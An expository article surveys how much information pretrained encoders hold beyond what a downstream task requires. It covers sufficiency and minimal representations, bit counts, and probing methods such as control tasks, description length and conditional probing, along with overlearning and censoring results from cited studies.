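# Information in Pretrained Encoders Beyond What a Task Requires

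## What does a task require of an encoder, and what counts as surplus?

In machine learning, an encoder is the part of a model that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into one or more vectors, called the input's representation. Another component, the head, uses the representation to perform a task, such as identifying the topic of the sentence or the kind of animal in the image. Developers split models this way largely to avoid training a new encoder for each task. A good image encoder can take millions of pictures to train, while a head can be a single layer of weights. Because one encoder often serves many heads, its representations tend to contain more information about the input than any one task requires. How much more depends on how "requires" is defined.

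Suppose a conservation charity wants to sort photographs of birds by family, such as herons, finches and owls. It has only a few thousand labelled pictures, so it starts from an encoder that somebody else has already trained, or pretrained, on a much larger collection. Naming the family is the downstream task, which may differ from the pretraining task. The charity can keep the encoder frozen, with its weights fixed, and train only a head. Or it can fine-tune the encoder by continuing to train its weights on the family labels. To find out what information the frozen encoder's representations contain, a researcher can also train a probe, a small separate model that uses them to predict something else, such as the bird's sex. The probe is used only for this measurement and plays no part in naming the family.

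A bird's family does not depend on its sex, its age or the branch it sits on, but a trained encoder may still represent these details. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an image encoder on 214 million pictures of organisms, with text labels giving each organism's names and place in the biological classification. The classification does not include sex or life stage, yet the encoder's representations separated juveniles from adults and male birds from females, and did so better as the training set grew from 1 million pictures to 214 million. Some of this ability may have come from the general image encoder they started with or the ordinary captioned pictures they kept mixing into the training. An encoder may also have to detect sex in order to identify a species, because males and females of many species look different, but the task does not require the final representation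 to retain this information.

### Sufficient and minimal representations

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives definitions that fit the charity's case well. It defines a task strictly, as a probability distribution over inputs and labels together with a loss, which sets the penalty for each answer given the true label. A representation is sufficient if some head, using only the representation, could give the answer with the lowest expected penalty for each input.

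An encoder merges two inputs when it gives them the same representation, so that no head can treat them differently. To be sufficient, it may merge inputs only if they have the same best answer. In the family task, it may merge a male and a female of one finch species, or two finches of different species, but not a finch and a heron. A minimal representation is a sufficient one that makes every allowed merger. If the charity scores only whether the family is right, a minimal representation encodes only which family is the best answer. Surplus information is anything a representation contains beyond what a minimal one would.

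When some inputs have more than one best answer, there may be no single minimal representation. For example, answers *a* and *b* might be equally good for one input, while only *a* is best for a second and only *b* is best for a third. The encoder can merge the first input with the second, because a head can answer *a* for both, or with the third, because a head can answer *b* for both, but it cannot merge all three. Sevetlidis treats this case separately and builds the main theory on unique best answers, which is a reasonable simplification for most classification problems.

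Sufficiency is easy to achieve, because the raw photograph is sufficient for every task one could set on it, and so is any representation from which one could rebuild the photograph. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, discuss an experiment in which earlier researchers trained a network to combine two noisy cues, froze it, and attached it to a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network performed optimally, but Kalburge and Lengyel point out that it could have done so even if the frozen part were a "copycat" network, which merely passes its inputs through. The result therefore did not establish, as it had seemed to, that the frozen part had computed how uncertain its two cues were. A head's good score is evidence that the representation contains enough information for the task, but not of how much else it contains.

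### Why the requirement depends on the loss

Suppose the charity asks only whether a bird is a finch. A blurred photograph has a 0.55 probability of showing a finch, and a sharp one has a 0.95 probability. (Only the two probabilities come from Sevetlidis.) Under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the best answer for both is "finch", so the encoder may merge them. Under log loss, the head must output a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. The best output is 0.55 for the blurred photograph and 0.95 for the sharp one, so the encoder must keep them distinct.

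If the two photographs are equally common, a head's best output after the merger is 0.75 for both. Its expected log loss rises from 0.64 to 0.81 bits per picture, but its accuracy does not change.

Other losses require different information. For a numerical target under squared loss, the representation must determine the target's expected value. Log loss is among the most demanding because it requires the full set of class probabilities. Under log loss, whether a detail is relevant can depend on the rest of the input. The water behind a duck doesn't affect the probabilities when the picture is sharp, but it makes a duck more likely when the picture is blurred. Even then, the representation needs only the resulting probabilities, so the encoder can discard the water after using it to compute them.

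### Counting surplus in bits

Information theory makes these definitions quantitative. The entropy H(A) of a quantity A is its uncertainty in bits. A quantity with *k* equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ *k* bits, so a fair coin flip has one bit. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A. If X is the input and Z is its representation, I(X;Z) is the amount of information the representation holds about the input.

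Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that every sufficient representation holds at least as many bits as the entropy of the best answer, and that a minimal one holds exactly that many. Any bits beyond this minimum are surplus. Real encoders rarely support optimal answers, so Nikolaou measures their surplus relative to the least informative representation that reaches the same expected loss.

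Sevetlidis gives an example small enough to count by hand. The input has three independent, uniformly distributed parts: S with 2 values, T with 5 and U with 7. The label is 0 or 1. When S is +1, the probability of label 1 is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on T. When S is −1, it is 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05. So S determines which label is more likely, T determines by how much, and U does not affect the label.

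A representation that holds all three parts distinguishes 2 × 5 × 7 = 70 cases and carries log₂ 70 = 6.13 bits. Under zero-one loss, the best answer depends on S alone, so the task needs 1 bit and the surplus is 5.13 bits. Under log loss, the head must output the exact probability. There are ten probabilities, one for each pair of S and T, so the task needs log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits and the surplus is 2.81 bits, which is the content of U.

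The 2.32 bits in T are therefore surplus under one loss and required under the other, so a claim that an encoder holds surplus information is incomplete unless it specifies the loss. Developers commonly train classifiers with log loss and then report their accuracy. An encoder that kept exactly the information needed to minimize log loss would still hold surplus information when judged by accuracy.

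Even a feature that helps to predict the label can be partly surplus. In Nikolaou's example, the input has 19 bits. Sixteen are irrelevant to the label, and the other three form a feature with eight values. Which label is more likely depends only on which half of the eight values the feature falls in, and how noisy the label is depends only on whether the value is odd or even. Classification requires only the first distinction, which takes 1 bit, while log loss requires both, which take 2. One of the feature's three bits is therefore surplus under either loss.

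### A common formula for superfluous information

Much of the literature counts surplus with a different formula. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, split what a representation holds about the input into a part that predicts the label Y and a remainder, which they call superfluous information:

I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y)

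The left side is the information that Z still gives about X once Y is known. The formula is still in use. For example, *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (Farndale, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) defines the minimal sufficient representation as the sufficient representation that minimizes the left side.

The formula works for ranking sufficient representations. Federici and colleagues use the information-theoretic definition of sufficiency, which coincides with sufficiency for log loss, and all representations that meet it have the same I(Z;Y). The one with the least superfluous information therefore also has the least information overall. However, the formula is problematic as a measure of the amount of surplus.

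The pair (S,T) shows this. It holds 3.32 bits about the input, and its surplus is zero because it is minimal for log loss. The label is noisy, so knowing both S and T reduces the average uncertainty about it only from 1 bit to 0.73 bits. I(Z;Y) is therefore about 0.27 bits, and the formula gives about 3.05 bits of superfluous information instead of zero.

| Representation | Bits held | Surplus, zero-one loss | Surplus, log loss | Superfluous by the formula |
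|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1.00 | 0 | not sufficient | 0.81 |
| (S,T) | 3.32 | 2.32 | 0 | 3.05 |
| (S,T,U) | 6.13 | 5.13 | 2.81 | 5.86 |

The formula goes wrong because it equates knowing the odds with knowing the outcome. S and T together identify which of ten biased coins produced the label. A head needs this information to report the right probability, but it gives little help in predicting a single toss. Nikolaou proves that this mismatch is nearly unavoidable. With two classes and a deterministic encoder, a representation can keep all the information about the label and nothing else only if the labels are free of noise or the input contains no information about them.

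Nikolaou also corrects the formula for log loss by subtracting its value for the minimal representation. For (S,T,U), this gives 5.86 − 3.05 = 2.81 bits, which is correct. The correction is zero when the labels are free of noise, because the label then determines the best report, but it may not be small when the labels are only close to certain. If the ten probabilities in the example all lay within 0.001 of 0 or 1 but stayed distinct, log loss would still require 3.32 bits. I(Z;Y) could be at most 1 bit, so the formula would count at least 2.32 bits of the minimal representation as superfluous.

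Counting bits in real encoders faces a more basic obstacle. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) explains that when a deterministic network has a continuous input and common smooth activation functions, the mutual information between the input and any layer is infinite. Researchers can get finite values by rounding the activations into bins, but the values then depend on the bins. Bit counts are best used to reason exactly about small cases, and most of the evidence about trained encoders comes from probes.

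### Present, decodable, used and redundant

Statements that an encoder "contains" or "represents" some property can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

A representation contains information about a property if the mutual information between the two is above zero, meaning that they have any statistical dependence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the vectors of language encoders such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. The encoder cannot add information about the sentence, and it loses none if no two sentences share a representation. The presence of information therefore does not distinguish an encoder that has done useful work from one that has copied its input.

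Decodable information is information that a given kind of probe can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages hold a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the cipher gets almost nothing from them. They therefore define usable information as how much the best predictor in a chosen family lowers its log loss when given the data. This equals mutual information if the family is unrestricted. Otherwise, computation such as decryption can increase it. Similarly, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder cannot extract it until the brain has processed the signals further.

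A claim that information is "decodable" must therefore specify the kind of probe. A probe may fail because it is too weak, because it had too few examples, or because the remaining information is not enough to answer the question. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a normally distributed variable with mean zero, where the representation keeps only the variable's square. Because the sign is lost, no probe, however powerful, can estimate the variable with a lower squared error than always guessing zero.

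A model uses information if removing or altering it in the representation changes the output. Su and Zhang give a two-coordinate example of information that is decodable but unused. The representation is a pair (M, Z), with M and Z independent, and the head answers with the sign of Z. A probe can recover M perfectly, but M never affects the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in trained vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at those positions flipped the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a parallel in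 human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

Kalburge and Lengyel distinguish two ways a model can leave information unused. The encoder may delete it, so that nothing downstream can recover it, or keep it in directions that the head's weights ignore. The bird encoder of Gu and colleagues seems closer to the second pattern. The differences between juveniles and adults lay roughly at right angles to the differences between species, so they hardly interfere with telling species apart.

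A head can use surplus information, because whether information is surplus depends on the task and the loss, whereas use depends on the particular model. Sevetlidis trained heads on 10,000 examples from the finite distribution. The head that received (S,T,U) had a slightly higher log loss than the head that received (S,T), 0.5073 against 0.5043 in natural-log units, though the best possible value is 0.5038 for both. The gap is little larger than the error margins, but it likely arose because the head with U had to estimate 70 probabilities where ten would do. Its answers therefore varied a little with U by chance, even though U was entirely surplus.

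Finally, redundant information is information that the representation stores more than once. A second copy adds no bits, so a vector that repeats S a hundred times is highly redundant but still minimal for classification. A vector that holds S, T and U once each has plenty of surplus without any redundancy. Federici and colleagues use the word differently, calling one view of an object redundant if it adds nothing to another view's prediction of the label.

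Experiments that discard parts of a representation can blur this distinction. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) kept a random 20 percent of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of an image network. A linear probe on these neurons came within 5 percent of the accuracy of a probe on the full layer in a ten-class image task. Because almost any random subset did about as well, the network must have spread the needed information over many neurons. The result doesn't show what else those neurons encoded. On a flower task with 102 classes, only about a fifth of the same layer's neurons could be removed before accuracy fell below 90 percent of the full layer's, compared with nine-tenths on the ten-class task.

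Text encoders give clearer evidence that the dimensions a task can spare are not always copies of the others. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two recent encoders performed almost as well on classification when the researchers cut their vectors to 8 dimensions, 0.2 percent of the original length. Retrieval, the task of finding the right document among many, got steadily worse as the researchers removed dimensions. If the discarded dimensions had only copied the remaining ones, retrieval would not have suffered. At least some of the information that classification could spare was therefore necessary for retrieval.

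## How do probes measure what an encoder holds?

Researchers train a probe much as they would train a head, but only to see how well it scores. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo to measure how well its vectors predict a word's part of speech. ELMo is an encoder that gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the surrounding words.

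In one experiment, researchers ran ELMo over the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which annotators have tagged every word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained a linear probe to predict the tags from ELMo's word vectors, using about 40,000 sentences. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the vector's coordinates for each tag and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusted only the probe's weights, not ELMo's. On sentences held out from training, the probe chose the right tag for 97.2 percent of the words.

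That score needs a baseline, because most English words nearly always take the same tag. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the experiment with a larger probe and also probed ELMo's input layer, where a word's vector ignores the context. The probe reached 93.7 percent accuracy on that layer and 97.5 percent on the next, so using context added only about four points.

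How well a probe performs also depends on which data are held out. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes predicted language learners' proficiency from encoders' vectors for the learners' texts. On held-out texts from the training collections, the probes' average agreement with the assigned scores was 0.587, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On texts from other collections, it was 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline. The probes had probably learned differences in language and topic that correlated with proficiency only in the training collections.

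### When the probe learns the property itself

A probe's high score may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the encoder holds. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation loses nothing about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. Similarly, a large neural network trained on the raw pixels of the charity's photographs might learn to tell male birds from female ones, but this wouldn't show that the pixels "encode sex" in any interesting way.

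Their remedy is the control task, which assigns each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses it for every occurrence of that word. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags could easily have come from its greater capacity to memorise. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points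 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, to 97.2 percent.

Control tasks have drawn two main objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. Memorising words is part of knowing a language, and it is unclear why a probe should be penalised for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74 percent on a control task. The selectivity measure would have ranked this method last among the probes, although the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective.

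These objections seem right about what selectivity can establish. It measures how far a probe could have got by one particular shortcut, recognising the word, and other experiments need other controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a written-out chain of reasoning would recover the right answer. Early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls, by 0.28 on average for one model and 0.26 for the other. (The scores are AUROCs, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

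Such checks can change conclusions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted six apparent successes as null results because their control scores were also high.

### Untrained encoders as a baseline

Another common control is to apply the same probe to an encoder with the same architecture but random weights. This shows how much of the score comes from the encoder's training rather than from the input and the architecture.

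Linear probes do surprisingly well on random encoders. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain that a random network computes many different nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth target. In their simulation, they generated each input from two hidden numbers. Once the random network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network.

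The effect also occurs outside simulations. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that generates molecules and found that an untrained copy came within 0.036 of its score on every chemical property. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training clearly had an effect that the probes did not detect. The gap was larger in *SAEBench* (2025), where probes reached 94 percent accuracy on a trained language model and 84 percent on a random one. A single random copy is also a noisy baseline. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed encoders of brain recordings, two random copies of the same encoder differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

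Some of the random encoders' success comes from flawed test sets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found that many test items in the 17 datasets they examined also appeared in the training data. In one part-of-speech dataset, looking up the training label correctly answered 98 percent of the test items. When they removed such items from a phrase-labelling dataset, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12 percent on the language encoder BERT and by 25 percent on a random version of it. Random encoders lost more accuracy than pretrained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets.

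Comparing a trained encoder with a randomly initialized copy tests whether training added information, which is slightly different from whether the encoder holds more than a task requires. If a probe can identify the speaker from either encoder's representations, training did not add that information, but anyone who obtains the trained encoder's representations can still extract it.

### Counting the effort as well as the score

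Voita and Titov replace accuracy with description length. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, she needs log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits to send each of 45 equally likely tags. If both have a probe that gives the true tag a probability of 0.9, she needs only 0.15 bits. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to give him one.

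The online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels at full price, and both train the same probe on them. She uses its predictions to send the next block more cheaply, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the true labels in the next one. A property that a probe can learn from few examples gets a short code. An alternative, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. The two gave similar results.

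The table shows the online code for real and random tags on ELMo, using a large probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none encoded them in fewer bits than the real ones. Code length also separated trained from untrained encoders more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech test, accuracy was 97.8 percent on a trained layer and 95.7 percent on an untrained one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

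Description length reduces the need to tune the probe by hand. But it combines how well a probe can eventually predict the property with how quickly it learns to, so two representations can have the same code length for different reasons.

### Strong probes or simple ones?

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues for the opposite. If the aim is to estimate the mutual information between a property Y and a representation Z, then any probe *q* gives a lower bound:

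I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|Z)

Here H_q(Y|Z) is the probe's average log loss in bits. It can't be smaller than the true uncertainty about Y that remains given Z, so the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, and restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, Z contains information about a property exactly when something can learn to predict the property from Z, so a probe that learns to do this shows that Z encodes the property.

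Mutual information does not measure what the encoder contributes. An encoder cannot add information about its input, because anyone who has the input X can run the encoder and obtain Z. Hence I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X), a result called the data-processing inequality. A perfect probe on BERT would therefore measure how much information sentences contain about grammar, rather than anything specific to BERT.

The paper accepts this conclusion, and its measurements show why something else is needed. It compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech when given BERT's vector and 0.39 when given fastText's. In Basque, they left 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. The true uncertainty can't be higher with BERT, because BERT's vector determines the word and therefore its fastText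 vector. The probes, each the best of 50, could not extract all the information from BERT's vectors with the data available. The paper ends by urging researchers to formalise ease of extraction, so the two sides disagree less than their advice on probes suggests.

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* illustrates what mutual information misses with three boxes that receive hard logic puzzles. The first outputs the solution, the second outputs it in a code of two nonsense words, and the third outputs a unique serial number for each puzzle. All three outputs determine the puzzle's answer, but only the first two boxes have done any work to solve it.

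Usable information captures this difference. Xu and colleagues call it V-information, after the chosen family V of predictors. If H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve when given Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without Z, then

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

Suppose the input consists of two fair coin flips, *a* and *b*, each coded as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The pair determines Y, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But no linear probe on *a* and *b* can beat guessing, so the usable information is zero. If an encoder adds the product *ab* as a third coordinate, then Y = a + b − 2ab, and a linear probe can predict it perfectly. The encoder has raised the usable information from 0 bits to 1 without adding any information.

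The right family of probes depends on who will use the representation. If the charity plans to attach a linear head, linear probes measure what that head could use. If it worries that somebody might extract the locations of rare nests, it should try the strongest probes it can train, because an attacker is not limited to linear ones.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose a more general criterion for choosing probes. Two models with identical outputs can have final-layer representations that differ by an invertible linear transformation plus a shift (an affine map). They argue that a probe family should not depend on which of these representations it receives. They prove that if the family must also have a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients and be closed under addition and scaling, it has to consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes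 are the degree-one case, but the theorem doesn't determine which degree to use. On one agreement task, a restricted form of quadratic probe raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points over linear probes.

A larger family also needs more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information shrinks as the sample grows, but their bound is looser for more complex families. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes in 72 settings with samples of 300. Small neural networks did worse than linear probes by a median of 0.015 AUROC, and beat them by more than 0.005 in only four settings. With so few examples, choosing the best-performing probe will usually mean choosing a linear one.

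### Conditional probing and correlated properties

Subtracting a baseline's score can hide what a representation adds. Hewitt imagines a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is used in an unusual way, and is otherwise zero. On his example sentence, a probe on context-free word vectors gets 75 percent of the tags right and a probe on the new representation gets 25 percent. Subtracting the baseline gives −50 points, even though the new representation holds exactly what the word vectors lack.

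Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the probe both. With B as the baseline, Z as the representation and square brackets for joining two vectors end to end, they compute

Perf([B;Z]) − Perf([B;0])

where Perf is the probe's performance and the 0 is a vector of zeros in the place of Z. In the example this gives +25 points. If Perf is the negative log loss, the difference estimates the usable information that Z adds about the property once B is known.

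Conditional probing helped with a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open. Part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. The first layer might have been ahead only because it made the word itself easier to recognise. The first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16 with ordinary baseline subtraction, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 with conditional probing. Easier access to the word therefore explained only part of the first layer's lead.

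Conditional probing is also suitable for measuring surplus, with the task's best answer as the baseline, B. Suppose most of the charity's duck photographs show males. A probe could then predict a duck's sex fairly well from its family alone, which even a minimal representation holds. Conditional probing with the family as B removes that part of the score.

Correlations in the probe's own training data cause a related problem. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes on two language models to score, for example, whether a restaurant review praises the service. In the training sample, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90 percent of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews in which people had rewritten only the remarks about food. For one model, these edits moved the service score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service, so the probes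 were partly measuring opinions of the food. The size of the shift depended on the probe, even though all these probes were about equally accurate.

The sentiment probes responded to first-person writing largely because of their training sample. First-person writing is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary product reviews, but when Klein selected a sample in which the two went together, the probes became sensitive to both. With balanced samples, most of the systematic effect disappeared. If balancing is impossible, choosing the probe that does best on cases where the two properties disagree reduces the problem but slightly lowers accuracy.

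### Predicting the representation from known features

An encoding probe predicts the representation from known features of the input, the reverse of an ordinary, or decoding, probe. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare how much different features contribute to the representation, which decoding scores don't allow. Their decoding probes on the speech encoder wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. These scores don't show which feature shapes the representation more, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes.

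They described about 230,000 short frames of recorded speech by their acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, syntax and words. They then used a regularised linear regression to predict the encoder's vector for each frame from all these features together, and measured the unexplained variance, which is the share of the vectors' variation that the regression fails to predict. To find a feature's contribution, they removed it, refitted the regression and recorded how much the unexplained variance rose, so a feature that only duplicates the others counts as contributing nothing.

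Speaker identity contributed less than acoustics or speech sounds in the general encoder and in a version fine-tuned for speech recognition. In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, speaker identity accounted for almost everything in the top layers. Decoding probes could still recover speech sounds from those layers with reasonable accuracy, even though removing speech sounds from the regression made almost no difference. In a separate test on BERT and the speech encoders, syntax and word identity each made a separate contribution, and word identity's was larger. So the correlation between words and grammar does not fully explain why syntax is decodable.

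Kutluozen and colleagues use the same reversal to tell trained encoders from random ones. In their simulation, linear probes recovered the two hidden numbers from both a trained, regularised network and a random one. When the researchers instead predicted activations from the two numbers, the numbers explained 99 percent of the variance in the trained network but only about 20 percent in the random one.

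These percentages depend on the features the researchers chose and how they coded them, and a linear regression misses nonlinear effects. They also measure shares of variance, not of information. A property can explain very little of the variance and still be perfectly decodable, so an encoding probe cannot rule out a privacy risk.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe can fail because it is too weak or has too few examples. Its failure therefore gives only a lower bound near zero on the mutual information, and the encoder could still hold any amount of information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

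A stronger probe may also fail to show what an encoder holds. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examined 72 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, readouts based on the model's own output layer failed, even though adding a suitable vector to the model's internal state could make it perform the task. A small neural network recovered the information in five of those ten, but none of the decoders worked in the other five.

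*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every probe tried so far fails, this is strong but defeasible evidence that the representation carries neither the property nor a close correlate of it. The evidence is stronger if the same probe, with the same examples, succeeds on the raw input or on another encoder. That success shows that the labels and the sample were adequate, and that the encoder under study has at least made the property harder to extract.

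## How much surplus remains when the task is known to need little?

A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, but the property is surplus only if the task does not need it, which is often unclear. For example, an encoder that judges whether one sentence follows from another might well need the tense of the verbs. Some researchers have therefore designed training tasks that cannot need a certain property, and then probed for that property anyway.

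### Sentence encoders trained on a single tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every pair, it could not help choose among the three answers. They trained one encoder on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of the whole collection, and froze both. They then trained a probe on each encoder to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones, using different verbs for training and testing so that the probe could not succeed by memorising them.

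The probe scored 82.8 percent on the encoder trained only on the past tense and 82.9 percent on the ordinary one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Restricting the training pairs to singular subjects or singular objects also made little difference to how well a probe could tell singular from plural. These figures are for an encoder that reads the sentence word by word in both directions and averages the results. With three other designs, scores under the two kinds of training never differed by more than 2.6 points, and the restricted encoder sometimes scored higher.

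The rule used to filter out present-tense sentences agreed with the probing collection's tense labels only 89 percent of the time, so some of these sentences probably remained in the training pairs. But the encoder seems unlikely to have learned as much about tense from them as it would have from an unrestricted sample.

Most of the information about tense came from GloVe, the set of word vectors the encoders started from, which had already been trained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the whole collection but started the word vectors from random values, the probe's score fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, which removed about two-thirds of its margin over guessing. Even with random starting values, the score was similar whether or not the task could use tense, at 63.1 percent after past-tense training and 63.8 percent after matched ordinary training.

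An encoder that sees only past-tense sentences has no reason to learn or discard the distinction between tenses. Researchers used a synthetic task to test what happens when an irrelevant property varies during training. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and the correct answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* from the trained encoder's vectors well above chance. When they shrank the encoder's hidden layer from 600 units to 10, accuracy on the task held steady but the probe's accuracy fell. Probes can also perform well on untrained encoders, so the larger networks may have preserved information about the *c* without learning to do so.

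### A gender classifier that reveals identity

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small image network to classify faces by gender, using 74,000 pictures of 500 people. The network was right 98.8 percent of the time. They then trained a second network to identify the person from the 64 units in the classifier's last hidden layer. It was right for 33.7 percent of the test pictures, compared with 1.4 percent for always guessing the most common person.

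They describe the attributes they recovered as statistically unrelated to the classifier's labels. This can't be true of identity, since each person in the collection has one gender label, but the effect on the baseline is small. For classification, a minimal representation of gender has only two values. A probe can predict at most one person for each value, so its accuracy cannot exceed 2 × 1.42 = 2.84 percent. The 64 units clearly held much more information about the faces than gender.

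In a second collection of faces, a probe on a gender classifier identified race with 62.2 percent accuracy, compared with 42.5 percent for guessing. Song and Shmatikov then trained gender classifiers on faces of only one race each and probed them with faces of four races. The probes were still 60.8 to 62.0 percent accurate. As with tense, they recovered a distinction that was absent from the classifiers' training data.

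### What censoring removes and what it costs

Song and Shmatikov also tried training the encoders to drop these attributes, a process they call censoring. In adversarial censoring, an auxiliary network learns to predict the attribute from the representation, while the encoder learns to do the main task and make the auxiliary network fail. Information-theoretic censoring adds penalties to the training loss for the estimated information in the representation about the input and about the attribute. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of their seven tasks, with results for the two methods marked "adv." and "inf.".

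| Task | Attribute | Task, uncensored | Task, adv. | Task, inf. | Attribute, guessing | Attribute, uncensored | Attribute, adv. | Attribute, inf. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Identity | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Gender | Race | 90.4 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 91.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
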